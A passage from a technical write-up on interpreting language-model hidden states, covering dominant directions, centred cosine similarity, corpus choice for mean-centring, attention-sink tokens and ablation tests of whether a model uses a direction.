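A dominant direction is a bigger problem because it can make the reconstruction look better than it is. In the earlier example of one token of length 1,000 among 999 of length 10, an autoencoder that reproduced only the long token would recover 91 per cent of the total squared length. Reporting the error separately for first tokens and ordinary tokens would show this failure.

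A model's features may depend less on architecture than its overall geometry does. Wang and colleagues (2025), as cited by Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, used sparse autoencoders and found highly similar interpretable features in transformers and Mamba.

### Checks that do not depend on the cause

The simplest precaution is to report the average cosine of random pairs, $a$, beside any other cosine. Inverting the earlier formula then gives the centred cosine, $r = (\cos - a)/(1-a)$. In GPT-2's last layer, where $a$ is 0.885, a cosine of 0.9 gives a centred cosine of only about 0.13, if the formula's assumptions hold. The random pairs should come from the same layer as the pairs under study and be similar to them in position and word frequency, since two first tokens or two rare words can have similar vectors for reasons unrelated to meaning.

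A report of a centred result should describe the text used to compute the mean. A mean computed from Wikipedia reflects what is typical of Wikipedia, so subtracting it from the hidden states of computer code leaves an offset that all the code shares. Repeating the calculation with a second corpus shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of text. The same applies to standard deviations and covariance matrices, which need more data to estimate.

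Any analysis of variance, principal components or averaged text vectors is also worth repeating without the tokens that act as attention sinks, such as the first token in a decoder or the separator tokens in BERT. If a dominant direction disappears when one token in 500 is removed, it reflects that token rather than the language in general.

None of these corrections can establish that the model uses a direction. Testing that requires changing the hidden state's component along the direction while the model runs and observing the output. The replacement value matters, as it did for the massive activations in Llama 2 7B. Setting the component to zero removes both its constant part and its variation between tokens, whereas setting it to its mean removes only the variation, so only the second test shows whether differences along the direction matter. A fair control removes an equal amount of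 variance along other directions, because a large change to a hidden state is likely to affect the output whatever the direction represents.
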